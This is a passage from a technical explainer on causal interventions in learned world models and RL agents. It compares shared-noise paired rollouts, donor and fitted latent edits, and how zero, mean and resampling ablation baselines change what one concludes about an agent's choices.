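Even without an edit, random sampling soon separates two DreamerV3 rollouts from the same latent. Suppose each of the code's 32 variables has two possible classes, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. Two independent draws of one variable disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. The chance that two codes differ in at least one variable is

$$1 - 0.82^{32} \approx 99.8\%$$

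The differences then enter the memory and affect later steps. Comparing one edited rollout with one unedited rollout would therefore mix the effect of the edit with the effect of chance.

Ma, Shi and Xu (2026), in *Twin Rollouts*, define paired runs that avoid this. They write a world model as

$$x_{k+1} = G(x_{\le k},\, a_k,\, \varepsilon_k)$$

Here $x_{\le k}$ is the history so far, $a_k$ is the action and $\varepsilon_k$ is all the random numbers the model uses at step $k$. If the researcher saves these numbers, they can reproduce the rollout exactly. They can then run a second branch from the same history with the same random numbers, but with an edited state or different actions. Without that change, the two branches would be identical.

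For a categorical variable, the saved noise can be a number between 0 and 1 that selects the class. In the example, any number below 0.9 selects the common class. If an edit lowers that class's probability to 80%, the branches disagree only when the number falls between 0.8 and 0.9, which happens 10% of the time. With independent draws, the branches would disagree 26% of the time after the edit and 18% without it.

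*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to text. It compares an original text with the one an edited model would have produced from the same sampling noise, and finds that common interventions have considerable unwanted side effects. Researchers have to infer noise that could have produced an existing text, but they can save the noise when they run a rollout.

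Ma and colleagues also tie each random number to a time step. When a researcher edits $h$ and has to draw $z$ again, taking the extra random numbers from one continuous stream would shift every later draw, and the two branches would no longer share their noise.

To find out which parts of the image should change, the method copies the simulator's state and runs it both with and without the intervention. In a small grid-world demonstration with shared noise, the parts of the image that the intervention couldn't affect stayed almost unchanged, and the few differences that remained were the model's mistakes. Without shared noise, random differences filled those parts. The method has not yet been tested on a large video model, and it doesn't work when an action moves the camera, because then almost every pixel changes.

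A researcher who only wants the average effect of an edit could use independent noise and run many more rollouts. But to find out what the edit did in one particular run, they need to use the same noise with and without the edit.

### Repairing a wrong prediction

Yao and colleagues used paired runs to test whether a single edit keeps improving a world model's predictions after the editing stops. They tested DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM on Crafter, Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and CoinRun. The test set contained 229 events from 133 episodes or game levels, and they ran each one with three sets of random numbers.

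As in the earlier DreamerV3 example, each model predicted four steps on its own, the researchers edited its next prediction, and the model then ran for eight more steps. The paired branches also used the same actions, so the scores measure the world model's predictions, not an agent's choices.

For DreamerV3 and STORM, the donor's logits came from the real image for the edited step. For DIAMOND, the donor was the activation the model computed when it predicted that step from the four preceding real images instead of its own generated ones. Yao and colleagues also fitted ten editors, which estimated a correction without access to the donor's activation. The table gives the improvement over the unedited prediction in percentage points. Scores from different tasks aren't comparable.

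| World model | Task | Donor, edited step | Donor, next eight steps | Best fitted editor, next eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND | Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND | CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3 | Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3 | CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| STORM | Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
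| STORM | Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM | CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

The donor improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, and it beat the best fitted editor in eight. One of those eight wins, for STORM on Crafter, is uncertain after correcting for nine comparisons. The editors had only 15 to 36 training events per task, so their poor results may be due more to the lack of data than to the limits of what an editor could achieve.

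In five of the nine combinations, the donor's average benefit shrank as the researchers included more future steps. In one CoinRun example, the donor raised STORM's accuracy at predicting the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it, a much smaller gain.

The exception was DreamerV3 on Cartpole, where the best editor improved later predictions by 3.22 points and the donor by 0.92. The donor contains what DreamerV3 computes from the real image, so an edit that improves predictions more must do something beyond restoring that computation. It might, for example, compensate for errors in the recurrent state, which the donor doesn't change. An edit can therefore produce a better rollout without putting the model in the state it would normally reach.

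#### How this differs from ablation

These donors add correct information that the model's own prediction lacked. In resample ablation, the donor's information replaces the recipient's, usually to test whether the model needs what was replaced. The successful repairs show that the edited part of the latent can affect later predictions, but not that a randomly chosen donor would leave the rest of the scene intact.

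One of the ten editors is called "mean training delta", which sounds like mean ablation but is a different operation. Leaving aside a scaling factor and a limit on the size of the edit, it computes

$$a' = a + \mathbb{E}[a^* - a]$$

where $a$ is the model's activation, $a^*$ is the matched donor's activation and the average is over the training events. Mean ablation would instead write $a' = \mathbb{E}[a]$. Suppose a logit is 2.0 in the current run, its average is 0.5, and the donors' values are on average 0.3 higher than the model's own. The editor changes the logit to 2.3, which preserves the information about the current run. Mean ablation changes it to 0.5, which removes that information.

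The effect of the mean training delta on later predictions ranged from −0.13 to +0.37 points across the nine combinations. We can't infer from this how well mean ablation would work, and Yao and colleagues didn't test zero ablation either.

### Edits of equal size with different effects

The most direct evidence that a natural source isn't enough comes from a test with outdated donors. For DreamerV3 on Crafter, Yao and colleagues computed the donor from the image eight steps earlier instead of the current one:

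| Donor image | Average size of the edit | Effect at the edited step | Average effect over the next eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 73.64 | +2.71 | +1.24 |
| Eight steps old | 73.47 | −0.48 | +0.42 |

The edits were almost exactly the same size, and both donors came from real images. But the old image showed a scene that had since changed, so it made the immediate prediction worse. The small later benefit may come from parts of the scene that had stayed the same, such as the terrain.

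Yao and colleagues didn't measure how typical the outdated latents were. If the old code fitted the current memory badly, a test of the code given the memory could have caught it. In a slowly changing game, though, that test could easily miss an error this small.

#### Random edits of the same size

A random edit of the same size is a useful control because it shows how much of an effect comes from simply disturbing the model. In Crafter, the current donor gave an improvement over the next eight steps that was 1.37 points larger than a random edit of equal size gave. On DreamerV3 Cartpole, the successful editor gained 3.22 points, while the random control gained 0.24. The direction of the edit therefore mattered much more than its size.

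However, random edits don't show whether the direction has the intended meaning, because a direction that changes the whole scene can also have a much larger effect than a random one. The outdated donor is a better control for meaning, since its direction is natural but its content is wrong.

Yao and colleagues also tested a step in the donor's direction that was only as large as the editor's. For STORM on Crafter, one editor made later predictions 1.07 points worse, while a step of the same size in the donor's direction improved them by 3.43. The full donor improved them by 3.62, so the editor failed because its direction was wrong. For DIAMOND on Crafter, the same kind of editor improved predictions by 0.18 points and a step of that size in the donor's direction improved them by 0.48, but the full donor improved them by 10.76, so the main problem with the edit was its small size.

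#### Moving between stored states

One editor was designed to follow the geometry of natural activations. It stored donor activations from the training events and connected each to its nearest neighbours in a graph. It then chose a stored activation that was not too far from the current one and whose scene resembled the target, and moved towards it along the shortest path through the graph, up to a maximum distance.

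For DIAMOND on Cartpole, editing the latent made later predictions 2.94 points worse (95% interval −4.67 to −1.20), while a random edit of equal size had almost no effect. The same editor had improved later predictions by 3.83 points on the validation data, so the validation result was misleading. The editor did better in other cases, including a gain of 0.60 points for DreamerV3 on Cartpole.

The Cartpole experiment is a weak test of whether natural states are safe to use, because the network contained only 36 training events and a straight line between two stored states can pass through a region where no real state occurs. Still, it shows that building a path from real states doesn't guarantee that the model will predict the right future.

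Across all ten editors, three models and three tasks, the later effect was smaller on the test data than on the validation data in 68 of 90 cases. In 25 cases, an editor that helped on validation data did harm on test data. A researcher who chooses an edit because it works on a few examples should therefore check it on new episodes.

### Which part of the latent carries the edit forward?

An edit to DreamerV3's prior logits changes the code $z$, which then changes the next recurrent state $h$. The effect could persist through either part. To separate them, Yao and colleagues waited one step after the edit and restored one part to its value in the unedited branch:

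- **Restore the code:** combine the unedited $z_1$ with the edited $h_1$.
- **Restore the memory:** combine the edited $z_1$ with the unedited $h_1$.
- **Restore both:** return to the unedited latent.

They then measured the average share of the edit's benefit that disappeared over steps 9 to 24. Restoring both parts reproduced the unedited future exactly, which confirmed that nothing else carried the edit.

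They did the same with the other two models. STORM's memory is the transformer's stored history. DIAMOND has no separate latent memory and predicts each image from the previous four, so they compared the newest of those four with the three before it.

| World model on Cartpole | Edit | Benefit without restoration | Lost by restoring the code or newest image | Lost by restoring the memory or older images |
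|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Learned | 4.95 | 0.18 | 4.68 |
| DreamerV3 | Donor | 1.22 | 0.14 | 1.10 |
| STORM | Donor | 5.54 | 3.10 | 2.80 |
| DIAMOND | Donor | 12.88 | 14.09 | 0.91 |

In DreamerV3, almost all of the lasting benefit came from the recurrent state. In STORM, both parts contributed. In DIAMOND, restoring the newest image eliminated the benefit and made later predictions slightly worse than the unedited model's.

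The original edit in DreamerV3 entered through the code $z$ and changed the memory $h$, from which the model computes all later codes. Restoring $z_1$ corrects the code for one step but leaves the edited memory in place, so the small loss from restoring $z$ doesn't mean that the code is unimportant. To confine a code edit to one decision, a researcher would have to restore $h$ at the next step.

Restoring only one part creates a hybrid state, which could itself cause damage. To control for this, the researchers repeated the procedure after random edits of equal size. Restoring $h$ removed 4.62 points more after the learned DreamerV3 edit than after a random edit (95% interval 3.78 to 5.46). A general mismatch between the two parts is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

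The evidence is weaker for many of the other cases. Yao and colleagues ran these random controls for only three of the nine combinations of model and task, and they could clearly distinguish the result from zero in only five of twelve comparisons.

#### Edits that conflict with the history

A transformer can lose an edit because it rereads its history at every step. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) overwrites the latent at the last position of a transformer world model. The edited frame scored +0.61, where positive scores indicate the edited world and negative scores the original one. One step later, the model had largely returned to the original world, with a score of −0.63.

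To make the edit last, the study has the model regenerate each earlier frame from an edited latent, so that the history agrees with the edit, and then starts the rollout from that new history. In the illustrated example, the edit lasts through a 15-step rollout. The study suggests that a recurrent model might not need this procedure because it carries its state forward explicitly.

The restoration results for DreamerV3 support that suggestion, but they don't show that every edit to a recurrent state will last. An edit to the gem unit could still fade if $f$ recomputes that unit from other parts of the memory. Real observations can also restore the original information. If a transformer returns to normal after a one-step ablation, the ablated information may have been essential for that step but still available in the history.

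### Testing an edit against a known future

In a simulator, a researcher can change one physical quantity and calculate exactly what should happen next. Yang Liu and Yuming Chen do this in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. Their simulator contains two discs that move around a square arena, bounce off the walls and collide with each other. The world model receives slightly noisy values for the discs' positions and velocities and stores them in a recurrent state of 192 numbers. The model does no random sampling, so the edited and unedited rollouts don't need to share sampling noise.

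The main edits change one disc's horizontal or vertical velocity. Both discs' positions and the other velocity components should stay the same at the moment of the edit, but later positions and collisions may change. The simulator supplies the correct trajectory for comparison.

#### Checking that the model can predict the intended future

Before testing smaller edits, Liu and Chen gave the model an observation with the changed velocity and let it update its state normally. Call the resulting state $h^{\text{changed}}$ and the original state $h^{\text{original}}$. They also added the full difference between the two to the original state:

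$$h^{\text{original}} + (h^{\text{changed}} - h^{\text{original}}) = h^{\text{changed}}$$

This is the same as copying the entire state from a matched donor, so it checks the intervention code. If the rollout from the donor's state were wrong, the model could not predict the intended future, and we would learn little about a smaller edit from its failure.

The models passed this check. In the three newly trained models that Liu and Chen kept for the final test, at least 92.2% of cases met all the criteria, whether the velocity had changed or not.

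#### A small edit followed by twelve free steps

They then looked for a smaller edit. For each model, they collected 1,024 differences between original and changed states and found the main directions in which the states differed. A linear formula used the discs' current state and the requested velocity change to calculate how far to move along each direction. The formula didn't use the donor's state for the test case.

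The researchers applied each edit once, then let the model run for 12 steps without new observations or further corrections. Edits with one or two directions failed. Of the numbers tested, four was the smallest that worked.

To count as a success, a case had to pass five checks. The edited velocity had to be close to the target, the quantities that followed directly from it (such as the discs' relative velocity) had to be accurate, and the 12-step trajectory had to match the simulator. Quantities that should have stayed the same had to do so, and the motion had to obey the simulator's rules. The table shows the share of successful cases in the three new models, with 256 cases per cell:

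| Model | No collision | Original run contains a collision |
|---|---|---|
| First | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Second | 100% | 92.2% |
| Third | 71.1% | 97.3% |

The threshold was 80% in both columns. Two of the three models passed, which met the rule Liu and Chen had set in advance. Random edits of equal size failed to produce the target result in all three models. Edits aimed at the wrong disc or the wrong time also failed.

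In the cases without a collision, the check on the edited velocity allowed an error of about 0.14 to 0.16, depending on the disc and direction. The requested changes were 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264, so a model that left the velocity unchanged could still pass this check for the two smaller changes. The success rates are therefore less impressive than they would be if doing nothing scored zero, and the random and wrong-target controls are more informative.

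#### Why the position edits failed

The same problem was worse when Liu and Chen tried to change a disc's position by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20. The intended edits passed the basic rollout test in all three models used during development, but so did random edits of equal size and no edit at all. Edits aimed at the wrong disc weren't clearly worse than the intended edits either, so the intended edits failed the specificity test at every size.

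If the position test used the same relative tolerance as the velocity test, it allowed an error of at least 0.217, which is larger than any of the requested shifts, so doing nothing would pass. This experiment couldn't demonstrate that the edits changed the model's position information in the intended way, but that doesn't show that the model lacks this information.

If an agent behaves normally after an ablation changes a position in its latent, the change may have been too small to matter. Using a matched donor with a clearly different position would help show whether the edit was too small or the variable is unimportant.

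#### The effect spreads through the memory

The successful edits used only four directions. In a linear approximation of the dynamics, about 2% of their effect remained in those directions after one step, and the rest spread into the other dimensions of the 192-number state. Even so, the models continued to predict the intended trajectories.

The information can move to other units while its effect on the future stays the same, so checking whether the edited units keep their new values is the wrong way to judge an edit.

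Differences in training data are another reason to be careful about applying the result to DreamerV3. Half of the training trajectories for Liu and Chen's main models contained the same kind of sudden velocity change that the edits later produced, so the models had learned how such changes should affect the future. DreamerV3 normally trains on recorded play, where an object may never change velocity without a visible cause. Liu and Chen also used no agent actions, so their experiment couldn't test whether an edit keeps its meaning when it changes what an agent does.

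### Imagined effects and real effects

Even a perfect edit can lead to a wrong future if the world model's dynamics are wrong. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tests the dynamics separately by changing the actions instead of the latent. The test runs the same changed actions for five steps in the simulator and the world model, from the same starting point, and checks whether the change has the same effect in both.

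Before evaluating the model's predictions, the method checks that a simple readout can recover the relevant quantity from the latent of a real observation and can detect the effect of the changed actions in the real outcome. If either check fails, an apparent error in the imagined outcome could come from the readout.

In the main experiment, the quantity was the body speed of a simulated cheetah, and the model was LeWorldModel, which learns from video without a reward signal. The table gives $R^2$, which measures how well the readout recovers a quantity or an effect. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score for the imagined effect means the prediction is worse than assuming that the actions have no effect.

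| Model and task | Current quantity | Real effect | Imagined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, Cheetah | 0.579 to 0.609 | 0.127 to 0.198 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| PreJEPA, Cheetah | Passed | About 0.390 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| LeWorldModel, Finger Spin | 0.539 to 0.555 | 0.733 to 0.789 | −0.869 to 0.367 |

All three LeWorldModel versions trained on Cheetah contained information about the current speed but predicted the effect of the actions very badly. The readout detected this effect much better in the real outcomes than in the imagined ones, but it was weak even on the real ones, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

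The error was easy to miss in the latent as a whole because the predicted and real changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 (1 means the same direction). But the part of the predicted change that affected the speed readout was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

The severe failure on Cheetah isn't a general property of world models. PreJEPA, which predicts features from a fixed image encoder, mostly made the effect too small. On Finger Spin, where a simulated finger turns a hinged object, only one of three LeWorldModel versions had a negative score. Imagined outcomes were still less accurate than real ones in every version that passed the initial checks.

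In an ablation study, the researcher should test the donor's full latent before any partial edit. Suppose a maze model is given a real donor latent with the gem on the left, but its rollout later shows the gem on the right. If a partial edit produces the same mistake, the edit may still have changed the latent correctly, because the model can't reliably carry the gem's position forward even from a real latent. To distinguish a faulty edit from an unreliable model, the researcher can compare the partial edit's rollout with the full donor's, and then compare the full donor's rollout with the simulator.

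Vakalis tested which parts of DreamerV3's latent reveal the current task quantity, but not how accurately the model predicts the effects of actions. Readouts from the posterior logits passed the required threshold in all four trained models. Readouts failed in all four when they used the sampled code, the most likely code, the recurrent state, or the recurrent state and sampled code together, though a more powerful readout might still find the quantity there.

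A readout from the logits may detect an edit's intended change even if sampling loses much of it before the actor receives the code. A failed readout from a single sampled code is also weak evidence that the edit failed. Checking the logits, the sampled code and the decoded future separately is safer, because the actor receives the code and the recurrent state but never the logits.

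## How does the baseline change what one concludes about the agent's choice?

An ablation can ruin a world model's predictions without changing the agent's next action, or change the action while barely affecting the predictions. To interpret its effect on a choice, one has to know how the agent uses its latent to choose an action.

### Where the agent makes its choice

DreamerV3's actor takes the current latent directly as input, so a researcher can edit the latent and compare the action probabilities before the model takes another step. The same edit might produce an absurd rollout, but that doesn't affect this action because DreamerV3 doesn't use rollouts while it plays.

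Some agents act without using the world model's internal state. One is IRIS, introduced in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022). Its policy receives decoded images, not the transformer's internal states, so ablating the transformer during play would change the transformer's predictions but none of the agent's actions. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024), which presents a successor to IRIS, still lists using the world model's internal representations for the policy as a future improvement.

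Planning agents do use rollouts to choose. PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer from 2019, and TD-MPC2, which controls simulated robots, imagine the results of many candidate action sequences. They then carry out only the first action of the plan they settle on. *TD-MPC2* (2023) scores a sequence by its predicted rewards up to a horizon $H$, plus an estimate of the return after that:

$$J(a_t, \dots, a_{t+H}) = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k R(z_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) + \gamma^H Q(z_{t+H}, a_{t+H})$$

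Here $R$ predicts the reward, $Q$ estimates the return from that point on, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Every candidate starts from the same latent $z_t$, so a faulty edit to $z_t$ can distort every score.

An edit can distort the scores without changing the agent's choice. Suppose the best plan for going right scores 10 and the best plan for going left scores 6. An edit that lowers both scores by 5 halves the best predicted return, but the agent still goes right. An edit that lowers only the first score by 5 makes the agent go left. This could happen only because the edit damages the model's dynamics more for plans that go right, and a researcher might then wrongly conclude that the edited part stored a reason to go right.

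Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) argue in *VIGOR* that planning makes unusual latents more harmful, because the dynamics model feeds its own errors back into itself. They trained agents on clean images and tested them with altered backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. On six simulated movement tasks, TD-MPC2, which plans with a world model, averaged 599, compared with 626 for DrQ-v2, which has no world model. On four robot-arm tasks, the scores were 40 and 41. If errors compound during planning, they didn't make TD-MPC2 much worse than DrQ-v2 in these tests. But the two agents differ in many other ways, and the tests altered the images rather than ablating the latents directly.

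A planner can also keep information outside the latent. *Dream-MPC* (2026) explains that TD-MPC2 starts each search from the previous step's solution, shifted by one step. The old plan can therefore still bias the search toward going right after a researcher has erased the reason for going right from the latent. To avoid this, the researcher can reset the planner's starting point in both the edited and unedited runs. TD-MPC2 also adds candidates from a learned policy that reads the latent directly, so an edit can change which plans the agent considers as well as how it scores them.

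TD-MPC2 also uses a different latent format from DreamerV3's one-hot code. It normalises the latent into groups of non-negative numbers, and each group sums to 1. Zeros violate this format, but an average of valid latents doesn't. In DreamerV3, an average of different one-hot codes is no longer one-hot.

### What each baseline asks

Suppose an agent that acts directly from its latent, like DreamerV3, must choose between right and left. Let $p(a, b)$ be the probability that it goes right when the ablated part is $a$ and the rest of the actor's input is $b$. If the researcher edits $h$, the model also has to recompute the code in $b$. The part's normal value in the run under study, $x$, is $A(x)$. The table uses $x'$ for a random donor run and $x^*$ for a chosen one.

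| Baseline | Fall in the chance of going right | What would the agent do if... |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $p(A(x), b) - p(0, b)$ | this part contained only zeros? |
| Mean | $p(A(x), b) - p(\mathbb{E}[A(x')], b)$ | this part had its average value? |
| Random donor | $p(A(x), b) - \mathbb{E}[p(A(x'), b)]$ | this part came from a random other situation? |
| Chosen donor | $p(A(x), b) - p(A(x^*), b)$ | this part came from one particular situation? |

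To ask whether an agent turns right because the gem is on the right is to ask what it would do if the gem were on the left. Only resampling from a donor chosen with the gem on the left tests this directly. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formally defines this interchange intervention, using "base" for the recipient's input and "source" for the donor's.

### One agent, four answers

Suppose a unit $x$ stores the gem's side as +1 for right and −1 for left, and the gem is on the right in 80% of the reference states. The agent uses nothing else to choose, and its chance of going right is the logistic function of $4x$:

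$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4x}}$$

With the gem on the right, this chance is 0.982. The mean of $x$ is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. With random donors, the average chance is 0.8 × 0.982 + 0.2 × 0.018 = 0.789.

| Baseline | Value written | Chance of going right | Fall | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | 0.982 | – | Right |
| Zero | 0 | 0.500 | 0.48 | Tied |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.917 | 0.07 | Unchanged |
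| Random donors | +1 or −1 | 0.789 on average | 0.19 | Reversed in 20% of runs |
| Donor with the gem on the left | −1 | 0.018 | 0.96 | Reversed |

This agent depends entirely on the gem's side, yet the measured effect varies by a factor of almost 15.

As in the earlier maze, the result of zero ablation depends on how the network encodes the gem. If the network used 1 for right and 0 for left, zero ablation would lower the chance by 0.96 instead of 0.48, and the other results would stay the same.

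Replacing the 4 in the formula with other numbers gives another surprising result. A larger number means the agent follows the gem more strictly.

| Multiplier of $x$ | Fall under zero | Fall under mean | Fall under random donors | Fall with gem-left donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

As the agent depends more on the gem, mean ablation makes the gem look less important. Mean ablation replaces the latent's value of 1 with its mean of 0.6, which is a weaker signal to go right, but a very sensitive actor goes right almost every time with either value.

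#### Probabilities and logits

The choice of measure can also create or hide a disagreement between baselines. The log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, equal $4x$ for this agent, so they start at 4. Zero ablation lowers them by 4, and the gem-left donor lowers them by 8. Mean ablation and resampling from random donors both lower them by 1.6, on average in the case of resampling, although resampling lowers the probability three times as much.

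Heimersheim and Nanda discuss this problem for language models. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. A measure that records only the top answer can miss a large effect that doesn't change that answer, or attribute the whole effect to whichever component does change it. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference between two logits most when measures disagree, but they warn that an edit can change this difference just by damaging the model and making the two answers more equally likely.

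For an agent with two actions, the log odds are the difference between the actions' logits. But DreamerV3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into the actor's probabilities for discrete actions. With two actions, this keeps each probability between 0.5% and 99.5%, so the log odds stay within about ±5.3, however strong the actor's preference is. A researcher can avoid this limit by reading the logits before the mixing.

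DreamerV3 samples its actions, so counting the agent's actual turns is much less efficient than reading its probabilities. Distinguishing a 98.2% chance of going right from a 91.7% chance would take roughly 170 runs with the edit and 170 without, for 80% power at the 5% significance level.

### A broken latent can look like a cause

Zero ablation makes the gem agent go right half the time. This fall in probability doesn't by itself show that the agent used the gem, because an agent that ignored the gem would do the same if the edit damaged its latent so badly that the actor chose at random.

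This has happened in practice, though in a model-free agent, which learns to act without training a model to predict the environment. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied an agent for a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent has a recurrent memory like DreamerV3's, which they edited to change the direction the agent would push a box. Weak edits sometimes failed to change the action, while strong ones could destabilise the agent and cause random actions. At the best strength they found, the edits had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases.

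A useful test is whether the agent takes the specific action that the new value implies. With four possible moves, an agent choosing at random would take the intended one a quarter of the time. At a fork with two options, it would do so half the time, so success there is weaker evidence. Testing both directions helps, because a broken latent that always sends the agent left would pass the test for left but fail the test for right.

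Another approach is to reduce the damage that zeroing causes. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the same kind of Sokoban agent, whose memory consists of channels, each with one value per square of the board. They set a channel's previous values to zero but let the network recompute its current values from the observation and the other channels. The channel loses what it stored from earlier steps, but its new values are closer to those that occurred in training. In DreamerV3, the equivalent would be to zero a unit of $h_{t-1}$ and run $f$, so that the actor receives the recomputed $h_t$.

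Ablating the 59 channels that seemed to store the planned path lowered the share of puzzles the agent solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Ablating a random 37 of the 59 path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. The 10.5% drop is harder to interpret, because it might mean that the other channels have some role in planning or that setting them to zero still disturbed the network.

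These ablations show that the path channels matter, but not what they represent. To test that, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the channels to make the agent take a particular different action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the channels that represent the movement of boxes, but only 53.2% for those that represent the agent's own movement. They attribute the lower figure to including situations where the agent was pushing a box, when the agent-movement channels don't affect its choice. The maze agent has the same problem in the corridor, where its next step doesn't depend on which side the gem is on. Averaging over the corridor and the fork would make the gem look less important at the fork than it is.

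### A mean can preserve the usual choice

In the gem example, the usual choice is right, and the mean is still a "right" value. If the recipient has the gem on the left instead, the same mean makes the agent go the wrong way:

| Baseline | Change when the gem is on the right | Change when the gem is on the left | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Mean | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
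| Random donors | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Donor with the gem on the other side | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Mean ablation therefore detects the gem's influence mainly in the 20% of runs where the agent should make the unusual choice. A researcher who studied only a typical run would conclude that the gem hardly matters, while one who studied only gem-left runs would conclude that it matters a great deal.

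The effect of mean ablation also depends on the reference dataset. If the gem were on each side equally often in that dataset, the fall for a gem-right run would be 0.48 instead of 0.07.

The last column of the table averages the absolute changes. Averaging the signed changes would be very misleading for random donors, which lower the chance of going right by 0.193 in 80% of runs and raise it by 0.771 in the other 20%, so the average change is exactly zero. The agent goes right as often as before, but no longer in the correct runs. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) avoids a similar problem in networks that predict a sequence of choices by comparing the effects of ablations in a way that doesn't let errors on different actions or trials cancel out.

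### A donor can share the tested value or change something else

Some random donors share the recipient's value, which dilutes the average effect. The average fall is 0.19, or 20% of the 0.96 fall caused by a donor with the gem on the left. If the gem were on the left in only 1% of reference runs, the average fall would be about 0.01, even though the agent would depend on the gem just as much. Reporting the effect separately for each kind of donor prevents this, but the researcher has to know which property to sort the donors by.

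A contrasting donor can also change too much. Suppose the door on the right is usually shut in runs with the gem on the left. The copied part of the latent may contain both facts, and the agent may turn left because of the door. To separate the two effects, the researcher needs a donor with the gem on the right and the same door shut. An out-of-date donor, like the one in the Crafter experiment, brings in wrong information about whatever has changed since.

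One experiment tested both kinds of donor on an agent's actions. For comparison only, since this network is model-free and has no recurrent latent, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that searches mazes for cheese. They found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer, that tracked the cheese's location. In 200 mazes, they replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes and looked at a square where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separated. (The cheese had always been near that corner in training, so the network sometimes went there instead.)

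Donors with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely action in 40% of cases. Donors with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%, though they should have changed nothing if the channels stored only the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also affect behaviour weakly through something other than that location. Without the same-location donors, a researcher might have attributed the full 40% to the cheese's location.

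The 40% isn't the full effect of the cheese's location either, because a cheese in a different place can still call for the same move at that square. The network also seems to track the cheese outside these channels, since moving the real cheese changed the agent's route more effectively than editing the channels did. If the simulator allows it, changing the real environment gives a useful reference for how large an edit's effect could be.

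### The next observation can undo the edit

An edit may change the next action but have little effect on the rest of the episode. If the gem is visible and the researcher replaces only $z_t$, the chance of going right can fall to 0.018, then return almost to normal one step later, when the agent sees the gem again. Some of the edit may remain in the agent's memory.

How much one changed action affects the total reward depends on the environment. At a fork with a one-way door, a single wrong step decides the outcome, but in an open room the agent can turn around, and its total reward may hardly change. A researcher who looked only at the total reward there might conclude that the agent doesn't use information about which side the gem is on, even though the edit had reversed its choice.

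When Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) stopped enforcing a worse plan on the Sokoban agent, it usually recovered by forming a better one and following that. They suspect this was partly because they had edited the agent's memory only at the square that the agent or box currently occupied, leaving contradictory information about other squares. So recovery doesn't always require a new observation. Later layers may even compensate within the same step, as in the self-repair seen in language models.

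Checking what the agent plans after the edit, as well as what it does, is helpful. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) edited a Sokoban agent's memory to mark certain squares as ones the agent would never step onto. It used a simple readout to decode the agent's plan from the memory after four steps, with and without the edit. If a readout shows the new plan for several steps and then the old one, the edit worked but didn't last. If the new plan never appears, the edit probably failed from the start, provided the readout still works on edited states.

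Repeating the edit at every step prevents the recovery, but the experiment then tests how the agent behaves when it never has the information, not whether it needs the information at one moment.

### The closest comparison of all three baselines

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) compared three baselines in a single world model, IRIS. IRIS turns each image into a four-by-four grid of tokens, each chosen from a learned codebook of 512 entries. In the Atari games Breakout and Pong, Zhang replaced one token at a time with zeros, the mean or a random codebook entry, and measured how much the transformer's predictions of the next tokens changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

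The 16 tokens ranked in almost the same order under all three baselines. In Breakout, the rank correlation was 0.93 between zero and mean replacement, and above 0.99 between zero and random replacement. The token covering the score and part of the bricks was the most important under all three, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens.

The experiment doesn't show that the choice of baseline hardly matters for an agent's choices, because it measured a prediction, and IRIS's policy doesn't read the transformer's internal states. The score's token can be very important for predicting the next image but irrelevant to where the paddle should move. To measure an effect on actions, one could replace the token before the decoder produces the image that the policy sees.

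With only 16 tokens, a high rank correlation can also hide an important disagreement. If one token fell from second place to eighth and the six tokens below it each moved up one place, the correlation would be

$$1 - \frac{6\,(6^2 + 6 \times 1^2)}{16\,(16^2 - 1)} \approx 0.94$$

This is slightly higher than the agreement between zero and mean ablation in Breakout. If that token contained the ball, the two baselines would lead to quite different conclusions about whether the model relies on the ball.

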